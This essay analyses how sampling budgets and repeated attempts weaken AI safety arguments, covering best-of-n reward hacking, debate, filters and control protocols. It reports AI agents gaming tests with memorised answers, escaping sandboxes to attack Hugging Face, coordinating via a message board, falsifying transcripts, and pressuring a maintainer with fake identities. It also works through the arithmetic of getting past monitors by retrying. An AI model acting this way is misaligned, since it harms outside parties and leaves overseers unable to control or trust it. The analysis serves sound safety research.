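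Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most double the probability of the better output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to include repeats, as with long replies.

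A low divergence is weak evidence of safety. If selection raises the probability of a dangerous reply from one in a million to one in a thousand, that reply adds only about 0.007 to the divergence. The benefits of selection also level off much sooner than its worst-case risk as n grows. Beirami and colleagues show that an output selected from n samples beats a single draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, as judged by the scoring rule used for selection. Going from n = 16 to n = 1,000 raises that limit from 94% to 99.9%, but raises the limit on a bad output's probability more than sixtyfold.

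### How a score comes apart from the goal

A score is an estimate of an output's quality, equal to the true quality plus some error. Choosing the highest-scoring of n outputs favours good outputs, but also outputs whose scores have large positive errors. As n grows, the winning score keeps rising, and more of the rise may come from error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made this measurable. They studied reward models, which are models trained to predict how highly people would rate an output. In place of human raters they used one reward model as the "gold standard", then trained others to imitate it. They could then select outputs with an imitation and check what the gold standard made of them. For best-of-n selection, the gain in true reward followed

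R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β are constants that depend on the imitation's size.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.3, values chosen only for illustration. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), or 1.67, which corresponds to n of about 43. The gain is 0.61 at n = 4, 0.80 at n = 16 and 0.83 at the peak, but falls to 0.66 at n = 1,000. A developer who tested n = 4 and n = 16 would see a clear improvement and might well choose n = 1,000, which gives worse results than n = 16.

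More human feedback helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and found that the best achievable gain rose in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square root by 40%.

### When a larger n does harm

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) define this kind of reward hacking as a decline in true reward that begins at some threshold while the score keeps rising. Research since 2025 has tried to predict where that threshold lies.

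Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far selection falls short of an ideal choice. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, and with quality on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at most

C/n + ε√n.

C is larger when the model seldom produces good replies, and ε is the scoring rule's root-mean-square error on ordinary replies. The first term shrinks as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good reply. The second term grows with n, and Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the harm from increasing n is real and not just a result of a loose bound.

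A small average error can do this much damage if it is concentrated on one reply. Suppose a scoring rule is perfect except that it gives the top score to a worthless reply that appears, on average, once in 10,000 draws. Its root-mean-square error is only 0.01, but at n = 10,000 there is a 63% chance that the worthless reply is among the candidates and is selected.

In one set of experiments, a small language model generated 8,192 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a reward model chose one. Compared with a single draw, accuracy was 5.6% lower when the weakest of four reward models chose the answer and 13.1% higher when the largest did. So a large n can improve accuracy, but only if the reward model scores answers well.

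Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain the turning point as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of answer have bell-shaped score distributions, with right answers higher on average and wrong answers more spread out. Right answers tend to win when n is small, but wrong answers win eventually because they produce more extreme scores. The two draw level at about

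n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²],

where μ is the average score, σ is the spread, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and the spreads by 0.4, n* is about 23. If the spreads differ by 0.3 it is about 260, and if they differ by 0.2 it is about 270,000. Such sensitivity makes the formula a poor basis for a safety limit unless the developer can estimate the spreads very precisely.

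On real data, such reversals seem uncommon at moderate n. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 replies per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the highest-scoring eighth of replies was at least as accurate as the average reply. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model gave its best results at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32. Three others reduced accuracy at every n above 1.

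However, Gui and colleagues also show that results from a limited pool of replies can't establish what happens with a larger one. A fault confined to the top thousandth of scores has almost no effect until n approaches 1,000. They therefore advise against extending a rising curve past the number of replies tested. Doing so relies on the same unstated assumption that weakens capability tests, that results hold beyond the tested budget, which here is n rather than tokens.

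These studies measured accuracy, not rare harm. Increasing n from 1 to 1,000 could raise accuracy by ten points while making a dangerous reply a thousand times more likely. The results show how selection exploits errors in a score, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often it will select something dangerous.

### Proposed remedies

The simplest remedy is to limit n. Gui and colleagues chose a limit for each task and reward model using half of the labelled data, then checked it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limits raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 percentage points compared with n = 32. Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. It fits two bell curves to the scores, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers and estimates n* from the result, so the estimate depends on the higher scores belonging to correct answers.

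Huang and colleagues change how replies are selected. Their method accepts a reply with a probability that rises with its score. A setting β limits the score's influence, so no reply can become more than roughly 1/β times as likely as in a single draw, however many replies the method considers. With the weakest reward model, this turned the 5.6% loss into a 0.9% gain, and with the largest it reduced the improvement by less than a percentage point. This is the most attractive remedy for a safety argument, because the developer sets the limit directly and a larger sampling budget can't raise it. The developer still has to choose β well, and the base model's failure rate has to be low.

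*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers the scores of replies that look unlike the model's usual ones, on the grounds that reward models are least reliable on such replies. With this change, accuracy on school mathematics problems kept rising as n increased, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell.

### Retrying until a test passes

Software agents often use tests instead of a reward model to score their attempts. They write a program, run the tests and try again until an attempt passes them all, then submit that attempt.

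Suppose each attempt passes honestly with probability g and passes by gaming the tests with probability h. If attempts are independent, the chance of ending up with a gamed pass within k attempts is

[h/(g + h)] × [1 − (1 − g − h)^k].

On a hard task with g = 1% and h = 0.1%, the chance of a gamed pass is 0.1% on one attempt, about 1% within 10 attempts and 6% within 100, and it levels off at 9%. On an easy task with g = 50% and the same h, it never exceeds 0.2%. If the task is impossible, every pass is gamed. A developer who measures gaming on easy tasks will therefore underestimate it on hard ones, even if the agent is no more inclined to cheat on them.

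Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) made such a measurement in *SpecBench*. Agents spent 100 steps speeding up code for graphics processors, and could see only how fast each piece ran in isolation. The researchers separately measured whether the code sped up the training of a full model. The share of tasks with an improvement only on the visible measure rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The agents' apparent progress became less reliable the longer they searched, though not all of these cases were cheating, since a legitimate improvement to one component may make no difference to the whole.

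In *SpecBench*, agents built 30 larger programs using visible tests, and the researchers checked the results with hidden ones. One search for a C compiler produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The same search also produced a 2,900-line table of memorised answers that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search procedure kept the table. Such deliberate exploits were rare. Across the benchmark, longer searches sometimes widened the gap between visible and hidden results and sometimes left it unchanged. Adding more demanding visible tests narrowed the gap from 35 to 9 percentage points on a database task but widened it by 25 points on the compiler task.

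Real attempts aren't independent, because an agent usually remembers the earlier ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. They often needed several games to discover the trick, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again. In such cases h rises during the run, and the formula above is too optimistic.

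*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models tests that contradicted their instructions, so they could pass only by cheating. Allowing several submissions raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%, and honest success on the ordinary version of the tasks from 80% to 83%. Retrying is less dangerous when a model has an acceptable way to give up. Letting the model stop and flag a faulty task cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9%, though it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

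Well-protected tests help too. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 very long software tasks and found attempts at gaming in 15 of them, but none earned reward. These attempts used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest work on the same task, so a token limit low enough to prevent gaming would also prevent honest work.

### Using the selector to screen for safety

A developer could object that selection can improve safety, because a system with 1,000 replies to choose from can discard every reply that looks dangerous and still have plenty left. This is a good argument if the screen is accurate enough. Let p be the chance that a single reply is dangerous, and m the share of dangerous replies that the screen misses. The chance that a dangerous reply reaches the customer is then at most nmp. At n = 1,000, the screen must therefore miss no more than one in a thousand dangerous replies to guarantee a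 result as safe as a single unscreened draw.

That miss rate has to hold for dangerous replies that score well, because selection is most likely to pick those. To show this with 95% confidence, testers would have to run the screen on about 3,000 such replies and find no misses. If only one draw in a million is dangerous, they would have to construct these replies deliberately. The scoring rule and the screen should also make different errors. If both were trained on the same ratings, the screen may well miss the same dangerous replies that the scoring rule wrongly rates highly.

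Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, tested the idea on simulated robots. At each decision, the robot's control model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator predicted how safe and how useful each would be. The researchers deliberately put errors into the simulator. In one test, they discarded every option that the simulator predicted to be unsafe and took the most useful of the rest. Even so, the number of unsafe decisions rose from 95 with five options to 161 with 75. This increase was far smaller than the fifteenfold increase in options, but no rule that relies only on the simulator's predictions could have prevented it.

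With safety and usefulness weighted equally, the flawed simulator still reduced the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% with one option to 9.1% with 75, averaged over all tasks and types of error. An error-free simulator reduced it to 4.5%. In the worst group of tasks, which the researchers picked because it showed the effect strongly, violations rose from 4% with 30 options to 16% with 50. Choosing at random among the high-scoring options, with better ones more likely to be chosen, could reduce violations for all three types of error, though no single setting worked best for all of them.

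A screen that checks only the reply left after selection, and blocks it if it looks dangerous, judges one reply per request. But if the system responds to each block by drawing another 1,000 replies, and repeats this until one passes, the developer has to multiply the bound by the number of rounds.

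## Restrictions and monitoring when an agent keeps trying

A control argument relies on restrictions and monitoring rather than on the system being incapable of harm or well behaved. For an agent, the main restriction is usually a sandbox, an isolated computer that runs the agent's code and limits its access to anything else. A monitor, which may be a person or a program, watches the agent and can raise an alarm or end the run. An agent that fails to get past a restriction may try again, so the argument depends on how many tries the safeguards can withstand.

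### The testers' best effort as an upper limit

In a control argument, a developer treats a red team's failure to get past the safeguards as evidence that the AI system would fail too. This inference depends on the premise that the system could do no better than the testers' best effort.

The premise is reasonable if the testers are more skilled than the system, know how the safeguards work and have at least as many tries. Suppose they make 1,000 tries without a breach. By the 95% limit used earlier, the chance of a breach could still be 0.3% per try, in which case an agent with 10,000 tries would almost certainly succeed. The testers' skill can make up some of the difference. If each of their tries is as likely to succeed as ten of the agent's, 1,000 failed tries by the testers are as strong evidence as 10,000 by the agent. But the developer needs evidence for that factor of ten, which will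 shrink as models improve.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers get days instead of weeks with a new model and often share a single access point with usage caps. These testers mostly measure what models can do, but the same limits on time and access would restrict a test of safeguards. A developer's own agents don't have these limits, and one OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 launched tens of thousands of agents.

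### Ending the run after a failed try

Suppose a restriction fails once in 1,000 tries on average. If nothing stops the agent, the formula for repeated attempts gives a 99.995% chance of at least one breach within 10,000 tries.

A monitor can lower this chance because each failed try may be the agent's last. Let p be the chance that a try breaches the restriction, and c the chance that the monitor catches a failed try and ends the run. The agent gets another try only if it neither breaches the restriction nor gets caught. With no other limit on the run, the total chance of a breach is

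p / [p + (1 − p)c].

With p = 0.001 and c = 0.5, this is about 0.2%, however long the developer lets the run go. The agent makes only two tries on average before the run ends. When p is much smaller than c, the result is close to p/c, which does not depend on the token budget, and few safety arguments have this property.

The risk still depends on the number of runs. If the developer restarts the agent each time the monitor catches it, for 500 runs in all, and fixes nothing, the chance of at least one breach rises to 63%. These runs contain about 1,000 tries, and they carry the same risk as 1,000 tries without a monitor because the restarts let the agent keep trying after the monitor ends a run.

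| Chance of catching a failed try and ending the run | Average tries per run | Chance of a breach in one run | Chance of a breach in 500 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.2% | 63% |
| 10% | 10 | 1% | 99% |
| 1% | 91 | 9% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 50% | over 99.99% |

An alarm counts towards c only if someone ends the run. If a monitor detects every failed try but the agent keeps going, c is zero.

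### Independence and shared blind spots

The calculation also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch each failed try, whatever happened on earlier ones. Suppose instead that it catches every try of one kind and none of another. Half of all agents use only the first kind, and the rest use only the second. A test that gave each agent one try would still find that the monitor catches half of the tries. But agents using the second kind would never be caught, so they would almost certainly succeed within 10,000 tries. The overall chance of a breach would be about 50%, not 0.2%.

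Developers often respond to imperfect safeguards by adding more, which is known as defence in depth. If two restrictions each fail independently once in 1,000 tries, both will fail on the same try once in a million, which gives a 1% chance of a double failure within 10,000 tries. If one in ten failures of the first restriction also disables the second, perhaps because both rely on the same software, the double failure occurs once in 10,000 tries and the chance rises to 63%. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether methods of making AI systems safe are similarly independent or share failures.

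Even independent restrictions give this protection only if the agent has to defeat them on the same try. OpenAI's technical report on the July incident recommends overlapping, independent controls because attackers would have to get past all of them "simultaneously". But an agent that keeps its access after defeating the first restriction can work on the second separately, and needs about 2,000 tries on average to defeat both, compared with a million if it has to defeat them at once. The defender therefore has to notice and repair the first breach before the agent defeats the second restriction.

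### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must turn a software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off its usual cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did less. Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained limited private data.

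OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software. The agents could therefore find flaws that the testers had missed despite their best effort.

OpenAI also had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the exposed credentials and blocked the flaw it had identified. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and by the next day agents had regained internet access.

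After the June alert, c stayed at zero because nobody ended the run. Some repairs were made before the July restart, but they lowered p only as far as they closed the remaining ways out, and they didn't change the model's training. According to OpenAI, the research model had trained while agents were using the message board and reaching the internet, so clearing the board didn't remove what it had learned. OpenAI detected the later activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

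The agents also worked together. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Suppose an attack requires five discoveries in sequence, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per try, and each agent has 100 tries. If 1,200 agents work alone, the chance that any of them makes all five discoveries is below one in 10,000. If they share every discovery, they can pool their 120,000 tries and will almost certainly succeed.

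Ending one agent's run in such a group doesn't erase its progress, because its findings remain available to the others. METR found that some agents risked ruining their own runs with experiments meant to gather information for the group. METR thinks the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, though it says the benefit of coordination is hard to measure.

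If agents can falsify the records that a monitor relies on, c may also fall as a run continues, and the calculation above understates the risk. METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified parts of at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, in small tests meant to help them fool an automated scorer. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no such attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

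### How much persistence mattered at OpenAI

OpenAI gave agents a range of token budgets, some far beyond those available in its products. OpenAI found that the longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and eventually use the message board. It concluded that agents using an "incredibly large amount of reasoning effort" were the main drivers of the incident.

This doesn't prove that agents become more reckless with each additional token, because a longer run also gives an agent more time to come across the board. Either explanation makes a breach more likely in a longer run, which is a problem for a control argument based on shorter tests.

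Impossible tasks made the long runs more dangerous. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

An agent that can solve its task may finish before it finds a way around its restrictions, just as an agent that retries until its tests pass may pass them legitimately before it finds a way to cheat. If the task is impossible, the agent never gives up, and no monitor intervenes, the run ends only when the budget runs out, so the chance of a breach keeps rising with the budget.

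Some agents even kept going after they had found an answer that would have earned full marks. They had cheated to get it and wrongly believed that the scorer would check their method, so they continued attacking Hugging Face to learn more about the scoring.

OpenAI responded by stopping ExploitGym, quarantining the research model's weights and delaying its largest training runs. It is building stronger isolation and training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning during all tool-using reinforcement learning and evaluations for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it used hindsight from the incident to improve its monitoring methods, so success on this case is weak evidence that they would catch a different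 kind of attack. They would also be less useful with models that don't write down their reasoning.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. Staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This can leave an agent running for an hour, which is a long time for agents that act quickly. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or about 290 an hour. If each action were an attempt with a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a breach, an hour's delay would carry a 25% risk of a breach. The real figure would be lower, because most actions were probably not separate attempts to cross a boundary.

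### AISI's incident

AISI had a similar incident later that month. In 122 runs with seven models, it was comparing two simulated networks that agents had to break into. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in ten of the runs, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

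Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. If Mythos 5 acts this way in 21% of runs, a test of five independent runs would miss the behaviour 31% of the time. Some of the actual runs were not independent, because later agents found and used instructions and accounts left by an earlier one.

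The actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, so agents had been acting outside their task for up to three days when its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

AISI lists persistence among the causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. But other agents took unsanctioned actions even with the correct instructions. Willison (2026) reproduces a diagram from AISI's technical report that shows the most serious run's timeline extending to 34.5 hours.

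The token budget may have limited what the agents achieved. A reader's comment under Schneier (2026), *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes AISI's prompt, which told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. The commenter also lists running out of tokens among the reasons Mythos 5 never solved the challenge in the runs with unsanctioned actions. If this second-hand account is correct, a larger budget could have let those agents continue for longer.

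AISI said in August that it was building tighter network controls, introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and adding checks that tasks are solvable by the intended route. Evaluators would also have to justify internet access each time. In October AISI published an update on its recent security changes and the remaining work. In the meantime, it had found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, so such controls were still needed.

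### Weak isolation or too many tries

Some observers draw a simpler lesson from these incidents. They think the isolation was poor and that a capable agent would have exposed this on any budget. Willison was surprised that AISI used no network sandboxing. Given that and the disabled filters, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". OpenAI describes another case, at the testing company Irregular, where a configuration error gave models internet access during tests that were meant to be isolated, so an agent would not have needed persistence to get online.

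This explanation fits the AISI incident well. AISI relied on the agents not to misuse their internet access, so the incident doesn't show how many attempts it would have taken to get past a network restriction. But open access doesn't fully explain the incident, because Mythos 5 took no unsanctioned action in 34 of its 43 runs.

There is a good case that the same explanation applies at OpenAI. According to METR, the software service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart. OpenAI also wasn't running its production safeguards or reasoning monitors on the evaluations. In later tests, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

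However, the sandbox did stop some attempts. OpenAI reported that an agent failed to reach the internet through the software service on 8 May, but that agents had succeeded by 26 May. A red team that stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the restriction worked. The claim that the fault would have shown at any budget is therefore too strong, although agents could get out much more easily once others had shared a method.

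Isolation lowers the chance that each try succeeds, but a persistent agent can make more tries. Suppose better safeguards reduce the chance of a breach from one in 1,000 per try to one in 100,000. The risk over 10,000 tries falls from near certainty to about 10%, but over a million tries a breach is again almost certain. The agent can now make a hundred times as many tries at the same overall risk, but the safety argument still depends on a limit on tries.

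Repairing the sandbox's isolation is still better than cutting token budgets, because a low cap would hide what the models can do. But evaluators who use large budgets to test for dangerous abilities also give agents more chances to escape. They need a red team to first test the sandbox against a comparable number of attempts, including attempts by agents that can share what they learn.

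## Arguments that compare the overseer's compute with the model's

Some safety arguments depend on how two budgets compare instead of on a fixed limit. One way to do this is to give a red team as many tries as the agents have. Other arguments assume that a judge, filter or monitor has enough compute relative to the model it oversees. Such an argument may hold when both budgets grow but fail when only the model's does.

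Let M be the compute a model can use to deceive its overseer, and let f(M) be the compute the overseer needs to catch it. If f(M) = M/10, an overseer with a tenth of the model's compute has just enough. This remains true if both budgets grow tenfold, but if only the model's budget does, the overseer has a tenth of the compute it needs.

Suppose an overseer needs f(M) units of compute to oversee a model that uses M units. Increasing both budgets by the same factor leaves the overseer with enough compute only for some forms of f. If f grows with the square of M, an overseer that had just enough compute will have a tenth of what it needs after both budgets increase tenfold. If f grows with the base-2 logarithm of M, raising M from a million to a billion increases the compute the overseer needs by only about half, because the logarithm rises from about 20 to about 30. A developer who relies on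 the ratio between the budgets therefore has to defend a claim about f as well as report the two budgets.

### How cryptographers state the attacker's budget

Cryptographers have long had to argue that a system is safe against attackers whose compute they can't control, and they put a limit on that compute into the definition of security. A scheme is (t, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for at most t steps can break it with probability above ε. Without t, the claim would be false for nearly every cipher in use, because an attacker with unlimited time could try every key.

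The Data Encryption Standard, which the US government adopted in 1977, shows why t matters. Its 56-bit key has about 7 × 10^16 possible values. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. The cipher had not changed, but a small organisation could now afford the compute needed to break it.

The successor standard uses keys of at least 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's search but adds very little to the computation needed to encrypt a message, so growth in computing power on both sides favours the defender against this kind of attack. Cryptographers haven't proved that no shortcut exists, but they are confident because outsiders have tried for decades to find one and failed. AI models get far less testing than this before release.

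AI oversight has no obvious setting that, like a longer cryptographic key, increases the compute a deceiver needs much faster than the compute the overseer needs. Debate is the most developed attempt to create one.

### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer before a judge who couldn't have worked it out alone. One system defends the answer and the other attacks it until they have narrowed the dispute to a point small enough for the judge to check. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) compare this to the board game Go, where no human could tell the program AlphaZero what move to play next, but it is easy to tell who has won a finished game.

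The original theory of debate unrealistically assumed that the honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps. An honest debater with a realistic budget might run out of compute and lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues replaced this assumption in doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater must be able to win using compute that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, even if the dishonest debater has no limit. The judge must need much less compute than either debater.

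Their simplest protocol covers a computation of T steps, some of which call for human judgement:

1. Debater A writes out every step and the final answer.
2. Debater B names one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step and decides the debate on it.

If A's answer is false, at least one step is wrong, and an honest B can find it by doing the computation itself. If A is honest, every step B could name is correct. Extra compute doesn't help the dishonest side in either case, because it can't change whether a step is correct. For a computation of T steps, the compute the honest side needs grows in proportion to T log T, while the number of human judgements stays fixed.

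So the argument doesn't depend on the opponent's budget, but it does depend on the honest debater's. During training, human raters settle the disputes. Once the model is in use, people trust A's output unless B objects, so B has to run alongside A on every request. A developer who gives A 50 million tokens but saves money by giving B only one million may have broken the argument's premise, and the judge would see only that B raised no objection.

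Human judgement also varies from person to person, and a second protocol allows for this. Suppose A leaves a study out of a review on caffeine and learning because its methods are clearly flawed. A must state how likely a human rater is to agree, say 75%. If B objects, the judge puts the question to raters, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

In this version, the number of queries to the judge grows with K², where K measures how fragile the whole computation is. If the probabilities of individual judgements shift by up to one percentage point, the final answer's probability shifts by at most K points. Debate therefore saves human effort only when K is well below the square root of T, the number of steps. For a million-step computation, K must be well below 1,000.

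A fixed number of judgements can still be more than a developer can pay for. With K = 1, the published protocol has the judge sample the disputed step roughly 20 million times. Researchers rarely try to minimize the constants in proofs like this, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues used different ones in a computer-checked version. But the theorem describes how the number of judgements grows, and a developer would still need to show that the actual number fits the budget for human raters.

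### Flaws that neither side can find

Both protocols require an argument that people could check in full given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that very powerful systems may reach conclusions for which no such argument exists. In those cases, debate runs into what Barnes and Christiano (2020) called the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose a dishonest debater splits a false claim into 1,000 plausible parts. At least one part is false, but testing any of them is so hard that neither debater knows which. Even if the honest debater is sure the conclusion is wrong, they still have to name a false part. If only one is false, a random guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. In the worst case, the dishonest debater can build such an argument in polynomial time, but the honest debater needs exponential time to refute it.

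The dishonest debater has the kind of advantage that a longer key gives someone encrypting a message. Suppose each added unit of difficulty takes the dishonest debater a fixed amount of compute and doubles the compute the honest debater needs for its search. Ten times as much compute then lets the dishonest debater add ten times as many units, but lets the honest debater handle only about three more. Equal growth in compute therefore makes the honest debater's position worse.

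The same three researchers replied in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, only has to give a probability that each part is true, without finding the false part. The prover must then pick a part and argue that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.

A prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't benefit from it. In the example, the estimator can give each of the 1,000 parts a probability of 99.9%. If the conclusion needs every part to be true and the errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of being true, so the argument fails even though nobody has located the flaw.

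The same arithmetic would also undermine a true conclusion that depended on 1,000 uncertain parts. The protocol therefore assumes that true answers have stable arguments, whose conclusions barely change when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. A historical claim that rests on many independent documents might qualify, but a long chain of deductions might not, because one wrong step ruins the result.

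Under that assumption, an honest debater can win with compute comparable to its opponent's. The newer protocol handles obfuscated arguments, which the 2023 protocols don't, but it lacks their protection against an opponent with unlimited compute. A safety argument based on it needs evidence that the two debaters have similar compute budgets in practice and that the questions people care about have stable arguments. The second condition is harder to test because nobody has a list of the true answers to such questions.

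### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, also from 2025, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debate to make it honest. The sketch rests on four claims, each of which involves a budget.

The agent must have become good at debate. This requires what the sketch calls exploration guarantees, or assurance that training tried enough different strategies to find the better ones. If a winning honest reply comes up in one training debate in a million, a run of 100,000 debates has only about a 10% chance of trying it at least once. A model might also avoid certain replies on purpose so that training never rewards them, which researchers call exploration hacking. If avoidance made the reply a hundred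 times rarer, the chance would fall to 0.1%. Training may therefore appear to have converged, or a capability curve to have flattened, only because the search stopped too soon.

The argument requires that being good at debate implies being mostly honest. Whether it does depends partly on how the agent's compute compares with its opponent's, because a dishonest agent could also be good at debate if it can produce arguments that its opponent doesn't have enough compute to refute.

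The agent must also stay honest after release. The sketch relies on continued training for this, which requires a steady supply of human judgements. If raters check 1% of the agent's work and its use grows a hundredfold while the number of raters stays the same, they will check only 0.01%. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the agent's behaviour could change.

Finally, the setting must tolerate some errors. The more results the company uses, the more false ones it can expect, especially if it picks each result from several candidates (best-of-n selection). False results may do little damage if colleagues repeat important experiments, but the setting doesn't meet this condition if a single one could ruin a project.

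Buhl and her co-authors present the sketch as a guide to open research problems, and don't claim that a developer could complete it today. It is already useful to developers because it separates three quantities that the claim "debate scales" leaves out: the compute needed during training, the compute of the opposing debater, and the number of decisions after release.

### Filters that cost less than the model

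Developers often use a small model to block harmful prompts before they reach a large one, because a filter that used as much compute as the large model would double the compute needed for every reply. In 2025, Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no filter using much less compute than the model can catch every harmful prompt without also blocking harmless ones.

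The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that any particular commercial model is one of them. It also doesn't show how often a filter fails. It is compatible with a filter that stops 99.9% of the attacks people attempt, and with a perfect filter that uses as much compute as the model.

Still, the result means a developer can't argue on general grounds that a good enough low-compute filter will catch every attack. The developer has to measure how many attacks the filter misses, and that measurement goes out of date if the model is upgraded and the filter isn't, because the ratio between their compute has changed.

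### More thinking time for the defender

Inference compute can also help a model resist attacks. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., OpenAI, January 2025) studied o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoning models that write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Letting them reason for longer made many kinds of attack less successful, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these attacks.

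However, longer reasoning helped little against requests that were themselves harmful, perhaps because it can be unclear whether the rules forbid a given request. Some attacks also aimed to make the model think less. When a model's thinking time depends on the prompt, an attacker can influence how much compute it uses to defend itself.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 openly available reasoning models, with budgets of between 100 and 16,000 reasoning tokens. They made a model answer at once when it reached the limit, and if it tried to finish early, they added "Wait" so that it kept reasoning.

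The results depended on the attack:

| Attack | Model | Share resisted at 100 tokens | Share resisted at 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions hidden in a document (prompt injection) | QwQ-32B | about 35% | about 75% |
| Attempts to extract a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | about 60% | about 80% |
| Openly harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | about 70% | about 70% |

Using 160 times as much reasoning against prompt injection cut the attacker's success rate from about 65% to 25%. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance, four attempts would give the attacker a 68% chance of succeeding at least once, and the defender would use 16,000 tokens of reasoning on each attempt. Real attacks vary in difficulty, so the chance might be lower. Still, a defence that looks strong against one attempt may not be worth its compute against an attacker who can retry with almost no effort.

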